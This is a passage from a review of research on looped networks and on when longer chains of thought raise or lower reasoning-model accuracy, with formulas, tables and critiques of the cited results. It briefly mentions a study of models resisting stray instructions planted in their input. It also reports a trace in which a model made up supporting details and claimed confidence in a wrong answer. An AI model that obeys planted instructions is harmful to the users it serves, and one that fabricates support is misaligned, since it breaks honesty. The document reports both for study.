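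In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) train networks whose stable fixed points correspond to valid solutions, which addresses correctness as well as stability. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, an ordinary network had 2.6% accuracy, while theirs reached over 99% when looped for the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers. Their method can also combine runs from several random starting states, so depth may not explain the whole gain.

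Most looped networks pass only their latest output to the next loop. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) changed this in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. TRM, a small puzzle solver with the usual design, peaked at 62.2% on Sudoku-Extreme after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Among puzzles that both TRM and the new network had solved, 36 updates later TRM had lost its solution to 19.7%.

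The new network, InfiLoop, carries forward a weighted average of all its outputs so far. If $h$ is this average and $z_i$ the latest output, the update is

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \gamma_i\,(z_i - h_{i-1})$$

A learned score for the latest output determines $\gamma_i$, which is between 0 and 1. It averaged about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved and jumped to 0.91 when the solution appeared, although nobody had trained the score to recognise solutions. InfiLoop reached 90.9% at 1,872 layers and kept every solution in the comparison with TRM. A version trained without the score reached 84.1%, so the benefit does not come from averaging alone.

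The "tens of thousands" in the title are 24,960 layer evaluations, or 12,480 passes through a two-layer block, and the test used only Sudoku. The score was 92.4% at 3,744 evaluations and 92.7% at 24,960, so nearly all the improvement came early. The fixed-point network by Movahedi and colleagues was also stable at 24,960 evaluations, scoring 91.6%. A TRM retrained with its published recipe scored 83.7% at the same depth, far above the peak in the first comparison, so a network that passes on only its latest output can still perform well at great depth.

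These methods require training a network from scratch. Liu and colleagues instead added small modules to models that were already trained. One module adjusts the size of each update according to the loop and the token, and another corrects the update's direction. They also clipped updates, shrinking any change to a token's state that exceeded a set limit down to that limit. Clipping reduces the very large first update they observed, but it cannot stop a slow drift, because small updates pass through unchanged.

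With these additions, Ouro's scores barely changed between 4 and 16 loops, at about 43 on TriviaQA and 66 on MMLU. The unmodified model scored higher on both tests with its usual four loops, at 44.0 and 68.3, though the modified model did slightly better on some others.

Even when a network keeps an answer stable, later positions can apparently still depend on the state behind it. Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer became readable, as a program might do to save computation. Even in networks that retained their answers well, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each position four loops later did not reduce accuracy. Similarly, a maze network trained to avoid overthinking solved none of 32 mazes with early freezing and all 32 when freezing was delayed by four loops.

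### Tasks whose state must keep changing

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) argues that a fixed point, where further loops no longer change the state, is the wrong target when each loop represents one step of a changing system. A fixed point suits a Sudoku solver because a correct solution should stay the same once found, but a weather simulation has failed if its state settles.

Such a network still has to keep small errors from growing. A digital clock could do this by rounding its reading to a whole number before adding one. A reading of 7.1 would then become 8, which removes the error and advances the clock. Similarly, the network needs to pull its state towards the set of valid states while advancing from one to the next.

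Kavuncu and Hafez tested this with Rule 30, a chaotic system in which each cell in a row of 64 switches on or off depending on itself and its two neighbours. They trained networks to advance the row by 1 to 12 steps, one per loop. A plain looped Transformer stopped producing correct rows somewhere between steps 18 and 31, and input recall did not help. Multiplying the carried state by 0.9 at every loop, with no other change, gave exactly correct rows 99.6% of the time at step 60. The residual scaling from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* also worked, with almost 100% of rows correct. The same technique can therefore stabilise both a network trained to settle into a fixed state and one trained to keep changing its state.

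But decay does not help the network remember earlier states. In a second task, the network had to keep advancing the row and recall previous rows. At the longest horizon, the plain network recalled 53.8% of rows exactly, and none of the versions with a fixed decay did better. A network that used the current input to set how much of each update to accept recalled 70.5%, but without decay it could no longer advance the row correctly by step 23. Of the designs tested, only LSTM-UT, which has a separate memory and learns when to let it fade, was among the best at both advancing the row and recalling earlier ones.

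## Why accuracy can peak as a chain of thought lengthens

A reasoning model's accuracy can rise and then fall as its chain of thought gets longer, even though, unlike a looped network, it never overwrites a right answer it has already written down. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports this peak in a range of models on ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of a state.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, each with its own formula. Splitting a problem into more steps may add chances of error, longer thinking may make the answers more varied, or a model attending over a long text may fail to track the current state of the reasoning.

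### Smaller steps, but more of them

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trade-off between the difficulty of each step and the number of steps. Adding 25 numbers in one step is hard for a language model. Adding them one at a time makes each step easy but takes 24 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the total wrong.

Let $T$ be the number of additions, $N$ the number of steps, and $M$ the number of additions at which a single step is certain to fail. Wu and colleagues assume that the calculation in each step goes wrong with probability $T/(NM)$, so halving the size of a step halves its error rate. The model must also pick out the right sub-problem at every step. This fails with probability $\sigma$, which depends on the length of the whole problem but not on the number of steps. If every step has to succeed, accuracy is, up to a constant factor,

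$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

With $T = 24$, $M = 24$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the formula gives these values:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions per step | 24 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 24% | 29% | 30% | 28% | 22% |

If $\sigma$ were zero, accuracy would keep rising, to 36% at 24 steps. The peak therefore comes entirely from the risk that attaches to every step no matter how small it is. When $\sigma$ is small, the best number of steps is roughly

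$$N^* \approx \frac{T}{M\sqrt{2\sigma}}$$

which is 5 in this example, close to the true best of 6. More capable models (larger $M$) need fewer steps. Harder problems need more, even though $\sigma$ also grows with $T$.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on such sums. They used a control token to set the number of additions per step, so difficulty could not confound the result. Accuracy first rose with the number of steps and then fell. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

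That fall is steeper than the formula allows. If all the steps in a solution are equally reliable, these figures imply an error rate per step of 0.8% with 5 steps and 1.6% with 24. The formula implies that this rate should go down as the steps get smaller. Something else about long solutions must make each step less reliable.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Wu and colleagues collected 60 solutions of varied length from each model to each of 30 hard competition problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion, and the largest model's longest solutions were up to 40 points less accurate than its solutions of the best length. But choosing the best length after seeing the scores favours lengths that did well by luck, and confused attempts tend to be long. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring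 Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the longest of several attempts at a question was on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one, which the same confusion could explain.

Other theories predict similar curves. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also predicts that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks with model size, but it attributes the effect of model size to larger models overfitting long traces. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a tree of choices that works best when each choice has a certain number of options. Once a trace reaches that point, lengthening it cannot reduce the error. Finding that the best length changes with difficulty and model size therefore does not show which theory is right.

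The formula also leaves out correction. Each value of $N$ represents a different way of dividing up the problem, not a later point in one trace. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further kinds of division, but a model that finds its own mistakes does not need to get every step right. Whether more steps help then depends on how often the model corrects errors and how often it makes new ones, as with the flips between right and wrong answers.

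### A wider spread of answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that the early gains from longer thinking are largely an illusion. They picture answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, centred on the right answer. If $\delta$ is the distance between the two centres and $V = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$, the average reward is

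$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2V}\right)$$

Longer thinking increases $\sigma_\pi$ and leaves the centres where they are. The wider spread at first puts more answers near the right one, but further widening scatters them so thinly that few land there. The reward is highest when $V = \delta^2$. With $\delta = 3$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the reward rises from 0.010 at $\sigma_\pi = 0.5$ to 0.081 at $\sigma_\pi = 2.8$, then falls to 0.038 at $\sigma_\pi = 10$. If the model's answers already centre on the right one, any widening lowers the reward.

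Ghosal and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, making them continue whenever they tried to stop. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. The researchers also measured the entropy of this model's responses, which is higher when they vary more. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy gained 1.5 points, then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

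The rise on GSM8K is hard to explain by spread alone. More varied answers lower accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, so the whole gain of 5.1 points would have to come from the remaining questions, which make up less than a fifth of the test. The model would need to get more than a quarter of them right just by varying its answers. It seems more likely that the model is correcting mistakes. This problem with the spread explanation doesn't appear under the bell-curve reward, which gives credit for near misses, whereas a mathematics test gives no credit for 41 if the answer is 42.

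Much of the measured entropy probably comes from how the model words its response rather than from differences in its answers. If 78.3% of answers are right, the wrong ones would have to be spread over more than a thousand alternatives per question for answers alone to give an average entropy of 3.0.

### Losing track of the state

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, study tasks in which a model has to follow an exact state through many operations, such as sorting a list by swapping neighbours. To work out the next state, a Transformer uses attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and combines their contents accordingly. Guo and colleagues propose that as the trace grows, the weights spread over more tokens and less weight falls on the ones that hold the current state. The error rate at step $d$ is then

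$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + g\,d$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting rate and $g$ is the growth per step. The chance of getting $m$ steps in a row right is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-m\,\varepsilon_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

The fitted values for GPT-4o are $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$. At a constant error rate of 2% per step, the chance of a perfect trace would fall to one half after about 35 steps, but with the growth included it falls to one half after about 22. The model solved 78% of 10-move puzzles and 34% of 30-move puzzles. If the error rate were constant, a 78% success rate on 10-move puzzles would imply 47% on 30-move puzzles, so the error rate does seem to rise with depth. But longer puzzles may also be harder to plan, which would raise the error rate for a different reason.

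Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the "deterministic horizon", and found it at between 19 and 31 moves in twelve models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.5. They describe it as the depth at which extended reasoning turns from helpful to harmful. But accuracy in their formula falls from the first step, so 50% doesn't mark such a change. Depth is also the minimum number of moves a puzzle needs, so greater depth means a harder puzzle rather than more reasoning about the same one.

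Attention loss can therefore produce a peak only if something else, such as splitting the problem, makes accuracy rise first. If error grows in the same way in the example with 24 additions, accuracy at 24 steps falls from 22% to 16% and the peak barely moves. Such growth in error would fit the results of Wu and colleagues, who found a higher error rate per step in the longest solutions.

The evidence that attention is the cause is indirect. In five open-weight models, accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of −0.68 to −0.74, but accuracy and the spread of attention both change with depth anyway. The study estimates that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the key tokens, which the study did not measure separately.

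### Telling the explanations apart

Guo and colleagues tried to rule out the rival explanation that models fail because they prefer the wrong reasoning length. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 traces of the ideal length added 0.9 points, below the 5 points they had set as the threshold for a wrong preference. But telling models the correct depth added 5.7 points on average, which exceeds that threshold.

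These results are weak evidence against Wu and colleagues, whose formula also predicts errors at the ideal length and does not predict how much fine-tuning should help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds themselves. A small model may also need more than 5,000 examples to learn the skill.

A better test would keep the number of reasoning steps the same and change how much earlier text the model can use. Deleting old text should improve accuracy if that text distracts the model's attention, but not if accuracy falls simply because every step risks an error.

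Aghajohari and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. They took a model trained to write one continuous trace of up to 24,000 tokens and, without further training, had it reason in chunks, each starting with only the question and the end of the previous chunk. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning.

This suggests that the length of the visible text itself matters. Possible reasons include attention loss and a lack of practice with texts longer than those in training. Chunking also changes when the model stops. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model that sees only a short text keeps working as if it had plenty of budget left. Very small chunks are harmful, though. With 2,000-token chunks, models without special training rarely reached an answer within the budget.

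Unlike the other two explanations, the variance explanation predicts that a majority vote over many traces of equal length will be equally accurate at every length, even while the average accuracy of single traces rises and falls. If longer thinking only spreads answers around a fixed centre, the most common answer should stay the same. If the vote also became more accurate, the longer thinking would have produced better reasoning.

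Ghosal and colleagues instead reported a comparison between one long trace and a vote among several ordinary ones, using the same total number of tokens. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points, while the single long trace lowered it by 11.8. Voting was clearly the better use of the tokens, but this would be expected under any of the three explanations, because ordinary traces avoid whatever problem long ones have and a vote discards scattered mistakes.

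### Forcing a model to continue

Much of the evidence for a peak comes from models that researchers forced to keep thinking. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to do this, called budget forcing, in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then added "Wait" when it tried to stop thinking. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17.

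Ghosal and colleagues made a model reason for longer in two ways. In one, they added "Wait" a set number of times and let the model finish each time. In the other, they kept adding it until the trace reached an exact number of tokens, then cut the reasoning off even if it was unfinished. They report that at 16,000 tokens, voting was around 22% more accurate than the first method and 47% more accurate than the second. The two methods gave very different results at the same length, so length alone cannot account for the losses.

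According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the gains in budget-forcing experiments come mostly at the short end, where the software cuts the model off before it has finished. Adding "Wait" to make the model continue sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and sometimes makes no difference. The accuracy curve therefore reflects two interventions, because the software interrupts the model before the point where it would normally stop and makes it continue past that point. If both reduce accuracy, the curve will peak near the model's usual length, even if longer reasoning could help a model that had learned to use it.

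Repeated "Waits" prompt a model to look for mistakes that aren't there, and they also produce text unlike most of what the model saw in training. Aghajohari and colleagues added "Wait" up to 20 times to the traces of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy without and with the added "Waits".

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
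|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 |

The two smaller models got worse on every test, while the largest was hardly affected. Ghosal and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the steep drops they found may not occur in larger models.

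On one geometry problem, the smallest model reached the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens. After each of the first two "Waits," it checked its work and confirmed 113. After the third, it tried another method, got a length that conflicted with its earlier calculation, and changed its answer to 15.

### A 32-billion-parameter model at 32 budgets

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, ran a budget experiment on two larger models. (They are a different team from Zhou, Rong and Lin, who used prefix probing.) They used budget forcing, including "Wait", to test budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. These are their results for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on GPQA Diamond:

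| Token budget | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Losses per gain | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.84 |

The second row compares flips from right to wrong with flips from wrong to right. At 10,000 tokens, losses outnumber gains, although accuracy has been rising up to that point. This would make sense if the count for each budget covered all changes from that budget to 16,000 tokens, as described in a note on the AIME results. A ratio above 1 at the peak would then show only that accuracy falls afterwards.

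The published numbers do not follow that rule. The GPQA ratio at 8,000 tokens is 0.93, so gains should outnumber losses from there on, yet accuracy drops from 54.8% to 53.1%. On AIME, the counts from 1,000 tokens onward are 142 gains and 31 losses, a net gain of 111 on a test with 60 problems. Losses then rise to 83 at 16,000 tokens, even though no later changes should be left to count. Until someone explains these figures, the flip counts cannot show when thinking becomes harmful.

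The accuracy curve is more useful, but it is only weak evidence that accuracy falls after the peak. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 2.5-point drop from the peak is about five questions, and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. Comparing the same questions at both budgets is a more sensitive test, but even if five questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in 16. The evidence would be weaker if questions changed in both directions. Choosing the peak after the fact, as the best of 32 budgets, weakens it further. The rise from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens is much larger, at about 28 questions.

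On AIME, the same model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, or about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for this fall, which is implausibly narrow for so few problems.

A check on whether forcing caused the fall in accuracy used 312 traces that had run past 8,000 tokens without it. Accuracy fell with length in these traces too, at a similar rate. But they were mostly on harder problems, so difficulty could explain the fall.

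They also read 80 AIME cases in which the model went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 it explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer, in 16 it made an error while trying another method, and in 10 the text became repetitive and unfocused. The errors in the 16 cases resemble the accumulating errors that Wu and colleagues describe, and the repetitive text could come from a loss of state. None of the three formulas describes the 54 reversals, the largest group. The inserted "Wait" may have prompted some of them.

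### Training for longer reasoning

Training can teach a model to stop at the peak of its return curve, though the peak remains. Wu and colleagues started with a small model that had learned sums with every solution length equally often. After they applied reinforcement learning, it came to favour five steps, the length with the highest accuracy. In their theory this always happens, because rewarding right answers makes the most successful length more and more common.

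Training can also change the length at which accuracy stops improving. The continuous model that Aghajohari and colleagues trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens levelled off at that limit, and another that they trained with a limit of 8,000 levelled off at about 8,000. The chunked model's gains continued up to 128,000 tokens, more than five times its training limit, and it solved some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140,000. The test could not have shown a decline, because the models stopped by themselves and a higher limit only let unfinished traces continue.

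Giving the chunked model a limit of 96,000 tokens and 150 more training steps on harder problems raised its accuracy further. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 49% on AIME 2024 with solutions that averaged 36,000 tokens, well beyond the lengths at which accuracy had declined in forced models of the same size.

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, found that training can make reasoning raise a model's accuracy instead of lowering it. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about recordings. Before training, it scored 68.6% when it answered directly and 65.2% when it reasoned first. Another model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and the right format, scored about the same without reasoning (74.5%) as with it (74.6%). Fan and colleagues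 also rewarded reasoning that was structured, relevant to the question and consistent with the answer, and their trained model scored 73.7% without reasoning and 77.1% with it.

The 77.1% figure slightly overstates accuracy because the best reasoning length was chosen using the test itself. Accuracy still peaked, at only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The reward penalised long reasoning, which may have kept the peak early. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 76.5% as reasoning lengthened.

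## Tasks on which longer reasoning misleads the model

On mathematics problems, accuracy usually rises with longer reasoning before it levels off or falls. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls from the start. They tested nine reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

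The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. To impose a length, they put a token budget in the prompt, added a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model to use all of its tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings instead. They then compared the average results under each budget. To study natural length, they left out the budget, generated five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

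When the model chooses how long to reason, comparing its short and long attempts can again mislead, because it may write more when it is struggling with a problem. Suppose a model gets half of its attempts right, and its wrong attempts always run longer than its right ones. The shortest of five attempts would then be right 97% of the time and the longest 3%, even if the extra text did no damage. A drop in accuracy when the experimenter sets the length is therefore better evidence that longer reasoning does harm.

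The table shows how three of the models changed as their reasoning got longer, first at imposed and then at natural length.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | worse / worse | flat / flat | flat / worse |
| Counting, code distractors | worse / worse | better / flat | flat / unclear |
| Predicting grades, no examples | worse / unclear | unclear / flat | worse / unclear |
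| Logic grids | better / worse | unclear / worse | unclear / worse |

### Counting with distractors

Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 counting questions with one to five mathematical distractors each, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as distractors. The answer to every question is 2. In one question with a mathematical distractor, the model has an apple and an orange, and according to a friend's riddle, there is a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The model has to work out how many fruits it has.

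With little or no reasoning, the models answered the mathematical version almost perfectly. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90%, whether the length was imposed or left to the model. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% when the length was imposed. DeepSeek R1 had the steepest drop, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, when the length was left to the model. Imposing longer reasoning on R1 had no such effect, so much of the drop may have occurred because R1 reasons for longer when it is confused.

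An instruction to use every token might lead a model to use irrelevant numbers. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a third version, telling models that they did not need to use the whole budget. With mathematical distractors, all three Claude models still got worse as they reasoned for longer, so that instruction cannot be the only cause.

One question that Opus 4 got wrong with extended reasoning mentions a board game and a video game. It adds a 13% chance that they are imported, a friend's opinion that there are probably no more than 38 games, and another that the number is probably even. Without extended reasoning, the model correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it twice concluded that there were two games, but went back to the percentages each time. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, because it took the word "calculate" to call for arithmetic.

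Only some distractors have this effect. When the added sentences were about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. The damaging distractors looked like material for a calculation. Gema and colleagues point out that trying to use everything in the prompt is often a good habit. It fails here because they added irrelevant material to the prompt.

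OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect with mathematical distractors. With code distractors, it became more accurate when made to reason for longer, though it remained less accurate than Opus 4. It struggled with trivial questions that Gema and colleagues wrote in the style of famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. When its reasoning length was imposed, o3 did better on questions with more distractors, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

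This suggests that o3 overfits to well-known problems, but not that longer reasoning makes the overfitting worse. Without a set reasoning length, o3's accuracy on these questions stayed fairly stable as its reasoning got longer, while the accuracy of Opus 4 and R1 fell.

### Predicting grades

In the second task, the model uses real data to predict a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10. The prompt lists the student's stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise, socialising and other activities. Study hours are the best predictor in these data, with a correlation of 0.73 with the grade.

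One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and was physically active for 9. The true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The longest trace included the argument that exhaustion would outweigh the studying.

The same shift appears across the 500 test students. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Sleep and stress predict grades poorly in these data, although it is plausible that tired, stressed students get worse grades, and a model can write at length about why.

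Not every model followed this pattern. When the reasoning length was imposed, predictions clearly got worse as reasoning got longer for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini, and partly for R1. They improved for Qwen3-32B and showed no clear trend for the others. When models set their own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades, all nine models became more accurate, and longer reasoning no longer reduced accuracy for any of them except o3-mini. The models looked for the most similar student and started from that student's grade. In one case, the closest match had a grade of 8.98, the same as the test student. With that example to work from, reasoning improved Opus 4's prediction from 8.7 without reasoning to 8.9 with the longest budget.

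The examples help only if they are relevant, however. Gema and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which grades rise with study hours overall but fall with them inside each group of students. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the test student's own group. It was 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another group, whether the models reasoned for 100 tokens or 20,000.

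### Logic grids

The third task consists of 200 logic puzzles from an existing benchmark. In one, eight people stand in a row, and each has a different hobby, sport, favourite flower, football team and so on. More than 50 clues narrow down who is where. For example, the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, who is immediately to the left of the Tennessee Titans supporter. The model has to identify the Titans supporter's position.

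At natural length, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts. At imposed length, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall, although Opus 4 got worse at middling lengths before recovering. The other models had no clear trend. (Gema and colleagues describe R1's results at imposed length as a pronounced decline in one place and as flat to noisy in another.)

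They conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. Confusion explains the same pattern at least as well, since a model that is already confused would reason for longer. In the shortest traces examined, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest, the models kept testing arrangements and doubting their own deductions. A solver has to do this when an early mistake has led to a contradiction. Requiring more reasoning mostly helped, so the logic grids are weak evidence that long reasoning does harm.

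### How far the results carry

Gema and colleagues designed their evaluation to produce declines in accuracy, so it shows that longer reasoning can hurt on some tasks but not how common those tasks are. On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one with irrelevant information added, longer reasoning did not reduce the accuracy of Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3. This was a mild test because the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens. On nine tasks where earlier research had found larger models doing worse than smaller ones, the same three models' accuracy mostly held steady or rose with more reasoning.

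All nine models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on 2026 models. The closest replication, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), also used models from 2025. Lee and colleagues generated five answers per question and ranked them by length, with and without a long, misleading passage before the question. Longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others without the passage, but less accurate on all four with it. Lee and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law, but they compared only the lengths the models happened to produce, so the pattern could arise because models write more when they are confused.

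*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on material planted with stray instructions. Reasoning often made small models worse at ignoring these instructions, but it helped larger ones.

Distractors can also lower accuracy without making the model reason for longer, so such a drop is not necessarily a case of overthinking. On the counting questions, more distractors led to longer traces, but in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote much less reasoning when a problem came with long irrelevant text or formed part of a larger task.

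### Factual questions

A model that answers from memory can also decline to answer, which changes what counts as harm. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models, without search access, on factual questions from three benchmarks, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They omitted this instruction for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of questions when given it.

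Their main measure is the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. If $a$ is the share of questions it attempts and $e$ the share of those attempts that are wrong, the ratio is

$$H = a \times e$$

A model can lower $H$ either by knowing more or by attempting less.

On SimpleQA, a set of short and obscure questions, GPT-5-mini's hallucination ratio $H$ rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. At 300 tokens, the model answered 22.1% of the questions correctly and 40.6% incorrectly, and declined the rest. If it attempted another 15% of the questions and got them all wrong, the share it attempted, $a$, would rise from 0.63 to 0.78 and $H$ would rise from 40.6% to 55.6%, with no change in the number of right answers.

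Zhao and colleagues found that the new wrong answers came mostly from questions that the models had declined at the lower setting. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of these answers were to questions it had declined, and 5.0% replaced right answers. Most of these errors therefore do not meet the earlier definition of harmful overthinking, because the model had not answered correctly at the lower setting. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see a flat curve despite the new wrong answers.

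The ratio also rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b when their reasoning on SimpleQA lengthened more than eightfold.

Two models improved. Grok-3 mini's ratio fell by 4.4, 8.0 and 1.7 points on the three benchmarks, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA and by about 8 on the others. But on SimpleQA, most of the wrong answers they avoided (93.1% for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) became "I don't know" rather than right answers. Longer reasoning mostly changed how often the models tried to answer, making some answer more and others less.

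Some models did gain accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Flash also gave more wrong answers at the larger budget, because it had tended to decline to answer when its reasoning was cut off.

A little reasoning can also be much better than almost none. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every SimpleQA question and got 82.4% of them wrong. The first 300 tokens of reasoning halved the share of wrong answers. The next 3,000 raised it again, though not to its original level.

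Zhao and colleagues also read traces from gpt-oss-20b and saw signs of confirmation bias. In one trace, the model first suggested that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was fairly sure and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. At low reasoning effort, it had considered a few possibilities and declined to answer.

The statistical evidence for this is less convincing. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, which the paper describes as appearing earlier. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably first appeared after about three times as many tokens. The figures do show that the model wrote far more text after first mentioning the wrong answer at high effort.

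In more recent tests, longer reasoning changes the results less. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks what models say about an artificial world against the known facts of that world. GPT-5.5's rate of false statements stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the highest setting. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

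In *HalluHard* (2026), which uses long conversations, higher reasoning effort did not consistently reduce hallucination in models that already reasoned. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found more hallucination in reasoning models than in non-reasoning models, but larger reasoning budgets did not increase it. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, the opposite of what happened on SimpleQA. The comparison is less certain because the model often ran out of tokens at the higher settings.

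There is also little support for a general trade-off between reasoning well and getting facts right. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specific change both improved reasoning and made a model less reliable on facts.

### Missing information and wrong cues

In both grade prediction and factual recall, the model lacks information it needs. Reasoning cannot supply that information, but it can lead the model to justify an answer based on a wrong cue, such as a student's lack of sleep or a half-remembered date. The counting questions, by contrast, contain the answer in their first sentence, so the harm comes entirely from the cue.

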